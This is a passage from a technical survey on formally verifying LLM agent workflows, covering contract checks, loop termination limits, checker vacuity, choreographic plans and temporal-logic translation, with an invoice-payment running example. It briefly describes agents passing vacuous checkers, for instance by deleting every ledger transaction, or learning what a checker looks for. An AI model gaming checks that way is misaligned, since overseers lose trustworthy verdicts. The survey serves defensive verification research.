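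A language model writes the contracts from the instructions for each step, which introduces another possible source of error. A manual review of 1,460 conditions in 12 workflows found 36 mistakes (2.47%), almost all of which made a condition too permissive. Correcting the mistakes changed none of the verdicts, but a single permissive condition could matter a great deal if it concerned which account to pay.

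To test whether the contract check predicts performance, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write candidate workflows for two benchmarks. For each benchmark, they randomly selected three workflows that passed the check and three that failed it, all of which had passed a basic syntax check, and ran them with five other language models. On 50 hard problems from SWE-Bench-Verified, a collection of real software bugs, workflows that passed solved 58.27% and those that failed solved 43.47%. On 100 questions about AI research papers, the figures were 36.60% and 27.53%. Averaged over both benchmarks, workflows that passed scored 11.94 percentage points higher.

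Each group had only three workflows, so the peculiarities of a single workflow could account for part of the gap. A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence because it compares a workflow with its own repaired version. The check had found that the steps in a failing software workflow could not see the earlier conversation. When the team let them see it, the success rate rose from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5.

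A workflow that fails the check can still succeed, as the 43.47% shows. Using the contract check as a gate would therefore block many workflows that often work. It may be more useful as a design tool, since it identifies which step lacks information and what is missing.

Wang and colleagues also remark that advanced language models seldom make structural mistakes when they write workflows. Chen and colleagues found many structural bugs, but they collected their reports from the issue trackers of software frameworks, so the two findings need not conflict. If language models come to write most workflows, checks on the shape of the graph will probably find fewer errors, and checks on data and permissions will matter more.

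The 11.94 points measure only task success. The benchmarks recorded whether the agent fixed the software or answered the question correctly, but not whether it caused harm along the way. An invoice workflow that goes straight from *read* to *pay* could satisfy every contract on its steps, and it would probably complete more payments than one that waits for a manager to approve them.

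## Loops that end only when a language model says so

A checker can show that no path through a fixed workflow reaches *pay* without *approve*, whatever the language model decides. But if the model can freely choose between finishing and repeating a loop, the checker can't show that the invoice will ever be paid, because one possible run repeats the loop forever. The checker therefore has to reject every such loop or assume something about how the model chooses.

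### A sound loop that never finishes

Suppose a supplier has delivered less than the firm ordered, and the invoice agent has to write a letter about it. One language model drafts the letter and another reviews it. The review leads either to *send* or back to *draft*. Nothing runs in parallel and every step has a path to the end, so the workflow is sound. Yet it allows the run *draft*, *review*, *draft*, *review* and so on forever. This isn't a livelock, because *send* remains possible after every review, even though this run never reaches it.

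Workflow soundness guarantees only that completion stays possible. Van der Aalst and colleagues assume strong fairness to conclude that a case will complete. They define strong fairness as every transition firing infinitely often in every infinite run. Under this assumption, the letter workflow cannot run forever, because an endless run would have to include *send*, which ends the case. Weaker forms of fairness are not enough. They point out that without any fairness assumption, every net with a loop would count as unsound.

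The fairness assumption is plausible for an office, where a clerk who sees the same letter for the tenth time will probably send it or telephone the supplier. But a language model given the same letter and the same instructions may raise the same objection every time.

Randomness in the model's answers doesn't guarantee that the loop will end, because the probability of approval can fall too quickly from round to round. If the reviewer approves with a probability of at least 5% in every round, whatever happened before, the chance that the loop is still running after n rounds is at most 0.95ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. But suppose the probability is 1/4 in the first round, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, perhaps because accumulated objections make approval less likely. The chance that the reviewer never approves is then (3/4) × (8/9) × (15/16) × … = 1/2, so half of the letters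 are never sent even though approval is possible in every round.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports an experiment that included a loop of this kind. A writer answered questions that required combining several passages, and a critic asked for revisions, for at most six rounds. Both were the small model Llama 3.1 8B. When only the critic's approval could end the loop early, it ran for six rounds on average, both on the 20 questions used for tuning and on the 60 test questions. The program recognized approval only if the critic's reply began with the word "APPROVED", so a critic that approved in other words would also have kept the loop going. Stopping after the first draft scored at least as well and used 86% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process).

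An earlier version of the project included a claim that the drafts must converge to a fixed point. Shrivastava withdrew it because nobody has shown that a language model's revisions get steadily smaller. Now the proof that the loop stops relies only on the six-round limit.

### The $47,000 loop had no exit

The $47,000 bill had a different cause. As Chen and colleagues present it, the loop between *analyze* and *verify* had no exit, so even a perfect language model could not have finished the job.

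Their analyzer, APSIS, detects this by looking for groups of steps that can all reach one another but have no valid exit. If the developer then added an arrow from *verify* to the end, to be taken when the model returns a passing verdict, an ordinary search for paths to the end would find nothing wrong, even though the two agents could still run up the same bill.

The evidence about the incident is limited. Chen and colleagues' source is a blog post by Anhaia, *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, which retells earlier reports. It describes two agents that sent each other requests for clarification for eleven days, with no limit on steps or spending. Anhaia writes that neither agent could declare the conversation finished, which fits a missing exit, but the post doesn't include the original program. It also lists costs for four weeks, which seems inconsistent with eleven days, and they total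 only about $25,700. The missing arrow is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that both faults occur. Their tool scanned 6,549 agent projects and reported 74 loops without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 of these by hand, in 47 projects. An exit was missing in 23 of the loops, and in 26 the end depended on the model's output. For example, when the model in an NVIDIA customer-service assistant returns an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." and calls the model again, repeating this until the answer isn't empty.

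The tool records an exit that depends on the model's output but doesn't count it as a limit. Fewer than 1% of the scanned projects are affected, perhaps partly because several popular frameworks provide their own limits.

### Counting the rounds

A limit on the number of rounds makes fairness unnecessary. If the letter may go through three rounds, the designer can draw them one after another as *draft 1*, *review 1*, *draft 2* and so on. The third review leads either to *send* or to *hand to a person*. This graph has no loop, so every run is finite. If the workflow is also sound and each step finishes, every run reaches the end. Without the branch to a person, a third rejection would leave the case deadlocked.

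The limit also has to cover the whole loop. Hou and colleagues point out that a cap on an inner agent's turns does not restrict an outer loop that keeps calling that agent. For example, allowing ten tool calls per draft does not limit the number of drafts. The bugs that Chen and colleagues found in active projects included a step counter that the program never reached and a failure counter that kept resetting to zero.

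A fixed limit doesn't depend on the quality of the work, so it can waste rounds on an easy letter and cut off a hard one. Shrivastava also tried stopping when two revisions in a row barely changed the meaning of the answer. On the test questions, this rule used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. The rule can save money, but the loop still needs a fixed limit because the drafts might keep changing.

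### Bounded loops and repairs

Bhardwaj and colleagues build a complete system around such limits. In their "bounded loop", a worker makes an attempt, an independent checker accepts or rejects the result, and a budget limits the number of attempts. They call the checker a gate, although it judges finished work rather than a plan. The checker must be separate from the worker, must not read the worker's account of what it did, and must run code that the worker cannot change. Only a pass from the checker counts as success, and no branch of the program depends on the worker announcing that it has finished.

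A single loop provably stops, because its counter starts at zero, rises by one with every attempt and never falls, and the loop ends when the counter reaches the limit. The proof holds whatever the worker or the checker decides, as long as each call to them returns.

A workflow made of such loops can still run forever if a later step can reopen an earlier one. Suppose the invoice agent has three steps, *read*, *match* and *prepare payment*, with three attempts each. Preparing the payment fails three times because *read* got the amount wrong. A repair edge then sends the case back to *read* and reopens every step that depends on it, with a fresh set of attempts. The repair needs those attempts to work, but a counter that can go back up no longer guarantees that the run ends. In a Petri net, restoring used attempts requires a reset arc, and reset arcs make workflow soundness undecidable in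 general. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore look for sufficient conditions for the run to end.

Giving each step its own repair limit does not guarantee that a run ends if reopening a step resets its limit. Suppose steps P and Q can each reopen the other once. P fails and reopens Q. Q then fails and reopens P, which resets P's limit. P fails again and reopens Q, which resets Q's limit. If the failures continue, the run never ends, even though neither step exceeds its limit. In the invoice workflow, a single step could cause such a loop, because when *prepare payment* reopens *read*, it also reopens itself. Separate limits would eventually run out if nothing reset them, but every other budget in this system belongs to a step and resets when that step reopens.

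The solution is to set one repair limit for the entire run and never renew it. The system counts past repairs from its permanent log rather than from memory, so a crash and restart cannot reset the count. When the team removed this safeguard as a test, the run did not stop.

To prove that a run with repairs ends, Bhardwaj and colleagues track a pair of numbers, the repairs left and the attempts left. With two repairs allowed, the invoice workflow might go like this:

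| Event | Repairs left | Attempts left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 9 |
| *Read* and *match* pass at the first attempt | 2 | 7 |
| *Prepare payment* fails three times | 2 | 4 |
| A repair reopens all three steps | 1 | 9 |
| *Read* passes at the second attempt, the others at the first | 1 | 5 |

The repair lowers the pair from (2, 4) to (1, 9) in dictionary order, which compares the first numbers and looks at the second only if the first are equal. "Az" comes before "ba" for the same reason. The pair falls even though the attempts left rise from 4 to 9 and the sum of the two numbers rises from 6 to 10. Every attempt lowers the second number, and every repair lowers the first. The pair cannot fall forever, because the first number can drop only twice, and between those drops the second can only count down from nine or less.

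The same reasoning gives the maximum number of attempts. With R repairs and a limit of mᵥ attempts for each step v, it is:

total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × Σ mᵥ

For the invoice workflow this comes to (2 + 1) × (3 + 3 + 3) = 27, which the firm can work out before it starts the agent. The true maximum may be lower. For example, if repairs only reopen the last two steps, it is 9 + 2 × 6 = 21.

The limit of 27 attempts bounds the total running time only if each attempt also has a time limit. All 69 loops in the team's catalogue declared a maximum running time, but the program checked it only between attempts. One loop with a limit of 120 seconds spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt. Once the team enforced the limits, they proved too short, because 65 of the loops allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, while a single turn by a real agent took a median of 48 seconds. The theorem also excludes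 runs that are waiting for a person, so an invoice can still wait forever for the manager's approval.

### Stopping without finishing

The theorem can hold even if the run stops with the task undone. For example, the invoice may still be unpaid after 27 attempts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five ways for an agent's loop to end: a verified goal, a cap on steps, an exhausted budget, a lack of progress and a fatal error. Only the verified goal is a success. When a loop stops making progress, the guide recommends saving its state and handing control to a person or a supervising program.

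Bhardwaj and colleagues ran into the problem themselves. One of their loops used up all its attempts on every run and halted, as they had proved it would. A missing setting had made the agent exit at once with empty output, before it did any work, but the log looked as though it had tried and failed.

### Checks that pass when there is nothing to check

A successful end is only as reliable as the checker's verdict. In one loop in the catalogue, an agent had to repair a set of accounts, and the checker tested whether debits equalled credits and whether every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting every transaction. The instructions forbade deleting rows, but the checker did not test for that. Bhardwaj and colleagues call such a check vacuous, a term from model checking for a condition that holds only because there is nothing to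 apply it to. In the invoice process, "every open invoice matches a purchase order" would be vacuous because it holds even if the agent deletes every invoice.

Another checker was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a list of known law reports, so it missed an invented case that cited a report not on the list. Because it found no citations, it passed the document.

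Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their checkers by deliberately damaging correct results and recording which ones still passed. They report 47 defects in a catalogue that had already passed review and shipped. They attribute all 47 to vacuity, but their own breakdown is more mixed. A checker accepted faulty work in 34 cases, 14 of them after a partial repair. It rejected good work in two cases, and in the other 11 it reported that it could not run when it should have rejected the work.

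After the repairs, the checkers accepted none of 209 damaged results. The team then left the checkers unchanged and tried a new kind of damage, which kept a document's structure but removed its content. The checkers accepted 14 of 60 of these results (23.3%), including a data-processing agreement with all the required headings and no text under them. The earlier score of zero mainly showed that the team had repaired everything its first tests could detect.

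Allowing more attempts makes a weak checker more likely to accept a faulty result. If a checker wrongly accepts a faulty result 5% of the time, independently at each attempt, a worker that produces only faulty results will have one accepted in 14% of cases with three attempts and in 40% with ten. The real rates could be higher, because a worker can learn from each rejection what the checker looks for.

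These error rates describe the checkers of one team, which also wrote the loops and the programs that damaged the results. The team did not test any other agent framework for comparison. Its trial with real agents was also easy. Four agents each attempted four tasks, and all 16 runs passed at the first attempt, so none needed a repair.

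## Plans written at run time and checked before they run

When a language model writes its plan at run time, the check has to run automatically, for every task, in the short time between planning and acting. A rejected plan can go back to the model with the reason it failed.

The checker needs a formal version of the plan. The model can write the plan in a formal language from the start, so the checker examines the same text that runs. Or the model can write the plan in plain English, and a translator converts both the plan and the rule it must satisfy into logic. The meaning can change unnoticed during translation.

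### One text for all the agents

A plan shared among several agents can deadlock. Suppose one agent reads invoices, another asks the manager and a third pays. If a language model wrote a separate program for each agent, it would have to match every send in one program with a receive in another, in every branch and for every order of events.

Choreographic programming removes that burden. The author writes a single text, the choreography, in which "the reader sends the invoice to the payer" is one statement. A compiler then derives a program for each participant, in a step called projection. It turns the statement into a send in the reader's program and a receive in the payer's, so neither half can be missing. Carbone and Montesi (2013), in *Deadlock-freedom-by-design*, built a programming model on this idea and tried a prototype on examples from multicore and service-oriented programming.

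*Mech* (2026) sets out the usual proof, which has two steps. First, a well-formed choreography that has not finished can always take another step. Second, the projected programs behave as the choreography does, so they can too. The proof applies only to choreographies that have a projection, and some have none. For example, if one agent picks a branch, and a second agent must act differently in each branch but is never told which one was picked, no correct program exists for the second agent.

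A language model may well write choreographies that break that condition. ZipperGen, the system described in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, avoids the need for it. Every choice and loop in its language has an owner, the one agent that decides. During projection, the compiler adds messages that carry the owner's decision to every other agent that takes part in any of the branches.

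The extra messages are necessary when, for example, agent A tosses a coin until it gets tails and agent B must perform one step for each toss. A and B exchange no other messages, so B can stop at the right time only if A sends it a signal in every round. With such signals, every valid workflow in the language has a projection. The combined length of the agents' programs is at most proportional to the length of the workflow times the number of agents.

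The workflow represents language model calls, tool calls and human decisions as closed boxes with declared input and output types. For example, in one human step shown on ZipperGen's project page, *Global workflows for LLM agents*, a person opens an email, sees a draft reply next to it, and responds.

### A plan that runs while its review is still open

The paper's introductory example has four agents. A planner makes a plan and decides whether it needs a review. If it does, a human reviewer writes a critique and sends it to an orchestrator. If it does not, the planner records that there was no review. In both cases the planner sends the plan to an executor, which carries it out and sends the result to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then writes a summary. Projection turns this one text into four programs:

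| Agent | Its own program |
|---|---|
| Planner | Make a plan and decide about the review. Tell the reviewer and the orchestrator. If yes, send the plan to the reviewer; if no, record that. Send the plan to the executor. |
| Reviewer | Wait for the planner's decision. If yes, receive the plan, write a critique and send it to the orchestrator. |
| Executor | Receive the plan, carry it out and send the result to the orchestrator. |
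| Orchestrator | Wait for the planner's decision. If yes, receive the critique. Receive the result and write the summary. |

The executor has no part in either branch, so it gets no message about the decision. The orchestrator needs one because, when there is a critique, the workflow has it take the critique before the executor's result. If it took whichever message arrived first, the executor might finish before the reviewer opened the plan, and the orchestrator would take the result first. The workflow allows no run that starts this way. Because the planner announces its decision, the orchestrator knows that a critique is coming and waits for it.

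An informal argument shows why these programs cannot deadlock. While work remains, there is an earliest line of the global text that some agent has not completed. Every agent has finished the lines above it, so the agents named in that line are ready for it. A local step can run at once, and so can a send, because sends never wait. If only the receive remains, the message is already at the front of the queue. This holds in every branch because each agent with a part in a branch knows which one the owner chose.

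Yet the paper points out that the review in this example influences the outcome without blocking execution. The planner sends the plan to the reviewer and then straight to the executor, and the two work at the same time. If the plan is to delete old records, the records may be gone before the reviewer has checked the plan.

In ZipperGen's language, two consecutive lines that belong to different agents can run in either order unless a message connects them. An invoice plan that reads "the manager approves the invoice; the payer pays it" therefore lets the payer pay first. To make the payment wait, the manager has to own a choice that has the payment in one of its branches. The payer's program then begins by receiving the manager's decision, and projection preserves that order.

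Both versions are free of deadlock. ZipperGen's validator checks syntax, types and data flow, and has no rule against the dangerous version. A separate check could catch it. A plan without loops has finitely many runs if the checker treats each decision as a free choice, so the earlier search for unapproved payments would work here too. The search would have to follow the order that the messages impose rather than the order of the lines.

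### What the theorem covers

The theorem states that every partial run of the projected programs can be extended to a complete one. This is the option to complete from workflow soundness, applied to programs that exchange messages. The proof is hard because agents move through the text at different speeds. The executor may be well into its work while the reviewer is still inside the branch above. The paper's Zipper lemma shows that the agents can always complete the earlier part in a way that fits whatever they have already begun of the later part. The proof assistant Lean has checked all the definitions and results.

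The theorem concerns finite runs. It assumes that loops end, that every call to a language model, tool or person returns, and that queues have no size limit. A separate Python program performs the projection. It follows the formal rules closely, but whether the running agents are a refinement of the workflow depends on that program being correct.

This gate checks only that the workflow text is valid. It doesn't search for deadlocks, as the checkers for workflow nets do, because a valid workflow cannot contain one. Checking validity is much easier than searching for deadlocks, and the language model needs no information about deadlocks.

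### Admitted plans and correct plans

ZipperGen can have a language model write a workflow while another workflow is running. The model receives the task, the actual input values, the names of the available agents and a list of permitted actions. By default, it may only arrange those actions in sequence; the developer must explicitly allow choices, loops or new actions. The generated workflow cannot access the surrounding workflow's variables or agents, and it returns only its final result. Permitted actions can still affect the outside world, for example by sending an email or moving money.

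The developers ran a small test of this arrangement. The task was to compute (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3 / (3 − x) with three calculator agents, for x = 2 and for x = 3. When x = 3, the last division is by zero, and the instructions set the result of the whole expression to 0. Each model had five runs per value of x. After a rejection, the model received the error message and its rejected text and could try again, up to eight attempts in total.

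| Model | Admitted at first attempt | Admitted within eight attempts | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Every admitted workflow ran to the end. The wrong ones all set only the division to zero, not the whole expression, and returned −10 where the answer was 0. This mistake affects the result only when x = 3, a case GPT-4.1 got right in one of five runs. Its wrong plans were valid, well typed and free of deadlock, but they didn't compute what the instructions asked for.

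The admission rate did not predict correctness either. GPT-4.1 mini always failed the gate on its first attempt and needed about four attempts on average, but it then had the most correct results of any model. The gate's error messages clearly helped that model.

These numbers are weak evidence. The developers present the test only as a check that models can produce admissible workflows at all. Six correct results out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%, and the test used a single family of expressions. The models are also several generations old. Newer ones would probably do much better on a sum like this, but the gate would still not catch any mistakes of this kind that they made.

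### Translating a plan into a state machine

Most people and most agents write plans in ordinary language. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had a language model translate such plans into models that NuSMV, an established model checker, can check. Each fact, such as "the manager has approved the invoice", becomes a variable that is true or false. The starting situation sets the initial values. Each action changes certain variables if its preconditions hold, and a counter moves the plan from one action to the next. The language model also writes a temporal logic formula requiring that the goal eventually holds.

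For a plain list of actions, NuSMV only has to follow the one possible run and check whether it reaches the goal, so almost all the difficulty is in the translation.

The test used plans from a simplified version of PlanBench, a benchmark for planning and reasoning about change. The only task in this version is to decide whether a plan is valid. For comparison, the same language models also judged the plans directly, without a formal step.

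| Model and method | No verdict | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, translation and model checking | 34.61% | 52.06% | 51.48% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgment | 0% | 80.37% | 79.95% |
| GPT-5, translation and model checking | 6.87% | 95.89% | 96.30% |
| GPT-5, direct judgment | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% |

The F1 score combines two rates that matter for a gate. With GPT-5's translations, 99.44% of the plans that passed were valid, and 93.34% of the valid plans passed, so the gate would have blocked about one valid plan in fifteen. These figures exclude plans whose translations were not well formed. Counting those as failures lowers GPT-5's accuracy from 95.89% to about 89%.

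For both models, direct judgment did better than formal checking, and with GPT-5 it took about a third of the time. However, a person can read a formal model, correct it and run the check again, which a bare verdict doesn't allow. This helps only if the formal model describes the same plan. Ramani and colleagues report cases in which GPT-5's translation passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. Their formulas also covered only whether a plan reaches its goal, while a firm worried about unapproved payments would need a formula that prohibits them.

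### One rule, four formulas

When a translated plan passes, the checker has shown that the formal plan satisfies the formal rule. To rely on that result, the firm also needs the formal plan to include every run the real plan can produce (an over-approximation), and the formal rule to permit only runs that the firm would permit. If either condition fails, a dangerous plan can pass and appear to have been proven safe.

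A translator might turn the rule "no payment before approval" into any of the four formulas below. F stands for "eventually", G for "always", ¬ for "not" and → for "implies". x U y means that x holds until y does, and that y must hold at some point. x W y means the same, except that y may never hold, as long as x always does.

| Formula | Approve, then pay | Pay, then approve | Manager refuses, no payment |
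|---|---|---|---|
| F approve ∧ F pay | admits | admits | rejects |
| G (pay → F approve) | rejects | admits | admits |
| ¬pay U approve | admits | rejects | rejects |
| ¬pay W approve | admits | rejects | admits |

Only the last formula gives the right answer in all three cases. The first requires both events, in any order. The second requires an approval after each payment, a mistake that the deployment rule in *Agentproof* encourages. The third, which uses U, prevents early payments but treats a refusal by the manager as a violation. All four are well formed, so they would pass a syntax check.

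Such slips occur in published work. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) translates "Heat water, add tea, serve" as F heat_water ∧ F add_tea ∧ F serve. This formula has the same form as the top row of the table, so a robot that served before heating the water could still satisfy it.

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025), which describes a planning assistant, contains another example. Its list of template translations renders "There is a dinner party on Wednesday 6:00PM" as G (Wednesday ∧ 6:00PM) → F dinnerParty. By the usual reading, G applies only to the bracket that follows it, so the formula means "if it is always six o'clock on Wednesday, there will eventually be a party". That condition is never true in a plan that covers a whole week, so every such plan passes, including one without a party. The check is vacuous, like the one that passed an empty ledger. Putting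 the whole implication inside the bracket would help, but the formula would still accept a party on Thursday.

A system can also have "verify" in its name without using a model checker. VerifyLLM translates the task into temporal logic and checks the formula's syntax with a standard library, but no program searches the plan for violations. Instead, a language model reads the plan a few steps at a time, with terms from the formula in its prompt, and chooses which steps to move, remove or add.

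Grigorev and colleagues measured how much each part of VerifyLLM contributes by comparing its edited plans with reference plans for household tasks. On their scale, 1 means an identical sequence of steps and 0 means nothing in common. The full system with Claude scored 0.183. It scored 0.178 without the temporal logic and 0.072 without the language model's review. The logic contributed almost nothing, and even the full system's plans had little in common with the references. VerifyLLM may be useful for editing plans, but its approval is based on one language model's assessment of a plan written by another.

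### How often a translation keeps its meaning

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the whole field. They support this with a benchmark result from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) were correct. PDDL describes a task in two files. The domain file lists the possible actions, with what each one requires and changes, and the problem file gives the starting situation and the goal. A conventional planning program then searches for a plan.

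In the benchmark, a language model receives the domain file and an English description, and writes the problem file. In one task, a robot must gather balls from several rooms into one. If the translation omits a ball, a planner can still solve the resulting task, so the usual test of running a planner would miss the error. Zuo and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that decides whether two problem files describe the same task. It fills in everything the goal implies, represents each task as a graph of objects and facts, and tests whether the graphs match apart from object names.

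In 96.1% of cases, GPT-4o produced a file that a program could read, and in 94.4% a file that a planner could solve, but the file described the right task in only 24.8%. Roughly three out of four solvable files would have led to a correct plan for the wrong problem. The upper figure, 34.2%, is for a different model, Gemma 2 27B, after extra training on the benchmark's own examples.

Part of the gap was due to notation. Models often declared object types in domains that have none, probably because they had seen other versions of the same puzzles in training, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored these declarations. So the 24.8% figure somewhat overstates how often GPT-4o misunderstood the task.

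It is also out of date. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on about 60 problems per setting, with up to two rounds of repair after the first attempt. The ranges below cover runs with and without a worked example in the prompt.

| Model | Same task as the reference (Planetarium) | Exact match with the reference (tasks with time or numbers) |
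|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 27–42% | 0–7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93–98% | 7–13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 22–25% |

The best models now make almost no mistakes on the kind of task that produced the 24.8%. But sixty successes in sixty attempts are consistent with an error rate of up to about 5%, which would be high for payments.

The right-hand column covers tasks in which actions take time or use up quantities, as real payments and deadlines do. Exact match is a very strict test, because a file can fail it by expressing the same task in another way. The automatic checks accepted 93% to 100% of what GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 wrote for these tasks. No equivalence test exists for these domains, so it is unknown how many of the accepted files kept their meaning.

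Rosa and colleagues had a language model compare each file with the English description, as a stand-in for a test of meaning. They checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. Three of the 12 files it had accepted were unfaithful to the description, and eight of the 12 it had rejected were faithful. In one set of tasks for GPT-4.1 mini, the share of files that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57% after repairs based on such feedback.

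These benchmarks are also easier than office work. Their English descriptions closely follow the structure of the formal file, and they come with a correct domain file, whereas an invoice agent isn't given a file that lists everything a bank transfer requires and changes. Because the benchmarks test the translation of tasks, they give only indirect evidence about prohibitions such as "no payment before approval".

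### What a person can repair

If automatic translation is unreliable, a person can review the formal rules before the checker uses them, and VeriPlan is built around this step. GPT-4 extracts the rules from a user's request, sorts them into categories such as fixed times and sequences, translates them into temporal logic, and then turns each formula back into English. The user ticks the rules that are right and asks for new versions of the others. Only ticked rules go to the model checker, which tests the plan and reports any rule it breaks. The language model then gets up to two more attempts to improve the plan.

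One of the three test scenarios is a version of an old river-crossing puzzle. A counselor has to take three relatives to another room one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together. One participant did not realize that the counselor could bring someone back until a plan included that step.

Twelve people each used four versions of the system. They rated the full version above a plain language model for performance, usefulness and satisfaction. A version that kept the model checker but did not let users review the rules also scored significantly lower than the full version on all three measures, which suggests that people saw little point in a check against rules they could not correct. Five of the twelve gave up on that version after at most two attempts, because the system had misread their rules and they could not fix the errors. One of them said that any later solution would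 need checking by hand anyway, "because I know the constraints are wrong."

These are ratings of perceived quality on a seven-point scale. Lee and colleagues do not report how many of the final plans were correct or how many wrong rules the users caught.

This kind of review lets people correct a rule that the system has misunderstood or add one that it has left out. For example, someone who knows the business will object if the screen shows "the manager approves every invoice after payment". Several participants also said that the list of rules helped them notice what they had left out of their own hurried requests.

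The errors in the four-formula table are harder to catch, because the user reads an English sentence while the checker uses the formula. A language model that translates G (Wednesday ∧ 6:00PM) → F dinnerParty back into English may well write "there is a dinner party on Wednesday at six", and the user will accept it. Short example runs would be a better test than a paraphrase. A program can work out which runs a formula allows, and a manager who cannot read temporal logic can still tell at once whether "pay, then approve" should be allowed.

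VeriPlan also has a language model translate the plan for the checker, and the user never reviews that translation. If the model drops a step, the checker will miss it whatever the rules are. Users can also weaken any rule with its strictness slider, because the checker is less likely to test a rule with a low setting. One participant set the rule against relatives walking around unescorted to 70%, although the scenario described it as a hospital safety protocol.

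A firm can avoid much of this by treating the rule and the plan differently. "No payment before approval" is the same for every invoice, so a specialist can write the formula once, try it on example runs and have the manager confirm the results. The plan is new every time, but it needs no translation if the language model writes it in a formal language, as with ZipperGen. Rules that arrive with a particular request, such as "pay these two, but wait for the warehouse before you pay the third", can't be prepared in advance, so someone has to review their translation while the invoices are on hold.

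## Whether a learned policy has a finite model to check

An agent that picks each action only after seeing the result of the last one produces no graph or plan for a checker to examine. One objection to verifying such an agent is that a learned policy has no finite formal model to check. If that is right, the Model premise fails.

The objection could mean that no finite model exists, that no algorithm can analyze the model, or that the model is too big to be useful. Only the third can be true of the invoice agent, and whether it is depends on how the agent is built.

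### A finite object with 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs

A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and its context window limits how many it can take in at once. Each of its weights has a fixed number of bits. The model is therefore a function with finitely many possible inputs, and in principle someone could write it out as a table.

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state is a text of at most K tokens, where K is the size of the model's context window. The model moves to a new state by adding a token, and once the window is full it also drops the oldest one. With a vocabulary of T tokens, the chain has T + T² + … + Tᴷ states.

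Zekri and colleagues wrote out such a chain in full for a toy model that reads only 0s and 1s and has a window of three. The chain has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, so they could give the model every possible input and record its answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, or about two pages of text, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ full-length inputs. Zekri and colleagues estimate that the chain for GPT-3, a model from 2020, has about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero transition probabilities.

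Most of these texts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates that only about T × bᴷ⁻¹ of them are meaningful, where b is the number of tokens that can sensibly follow a given text. But even if b were 10, the example would have 10¹⁰⁰⁴ meaningful inputs. A firm also can't ignore the gibberish, because anyone can send it to the invoice mailbox.

Starting from a single prompt makes the chain smaller, but the chain still grows with every token the model writes. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) therefore follows only the most likely continuations. At each step, the tool keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 90%, or until it has kept a maximum number of tokens, such as three. All other continuations go into a dead-end state. Storm, a model checker for probabilistic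 systems, then computes how likely the text is to have some property, such as bias.

The answer is exact for the part of the chain that the tool built. But if the tool keeps 90% of the probability at each step, only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, is left after ten tokens. A result of zero would then mean that the model produces no biased text in the 35% of cases that the tool followed, and the other 65% would remain unchecked.

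### What theorists have proved about transformers

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers that read a text of any length and answer yes or no. They asked whether an algorithm can solve the satisfiability problem, which is to determine, for any given transformer, whether it answers yes to at least one text.

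It matters for verification because proving that a network never does something means proving that no input makes it do so. Suppose a network reads the record of an invoice case and answers yes if the agent should pay now. The firm wants to be sure that the network never answers yes when the record contains no approval. An engineer could combine the network with a test for a missing approval, so that the combination answers yes exactly when the network does and the approval is missing. The firm's rule then holds if and only if no input makes the combination answer yes.

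Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a transformer answers yes to at least one text, is undecidable for idealised transformers. The proof uses a puzzle that gives some types of tile and rules about which may lie next to each other, and asks whether they can fill a triangle of some size that begins and ends with prescribed tiles. No algorithm can solve every puzzle of this kind. For each puzzle, Sälzer and colleagues construct a transformer that answers yes only to texts that spell out a correct tiling, and to all of them. Its first two layers compute the row and column of each tile, the third compares adjacent tiles, and the fourth combines the results. An algorithm for satisfiability would therefore also solve every puzzle.

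The construction needs numbers that become more precise as the text gets longer, which real hardware does not provide. With a fixed number of bits, the network can distinguish only a limited number of situations. If it answers yes to a very long text, then removing some stretch of that text must leave the answer unchanged. So if the network answers yes to any text, it also answers yes to one of at most exponential length, and an algorithm can search for it.

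| Numbers inside the network | Length of the text | Can an algorithm decide satisfiability? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited precision | Unlimited | No |
| Precision grows with the logarithm of the length | Unlimited | No |
| Any precision | Limited | Yes, but NP-complete or harder |
| Fixed number of bits | Unlimited | Yes, but NEXPTIME-hard in general |

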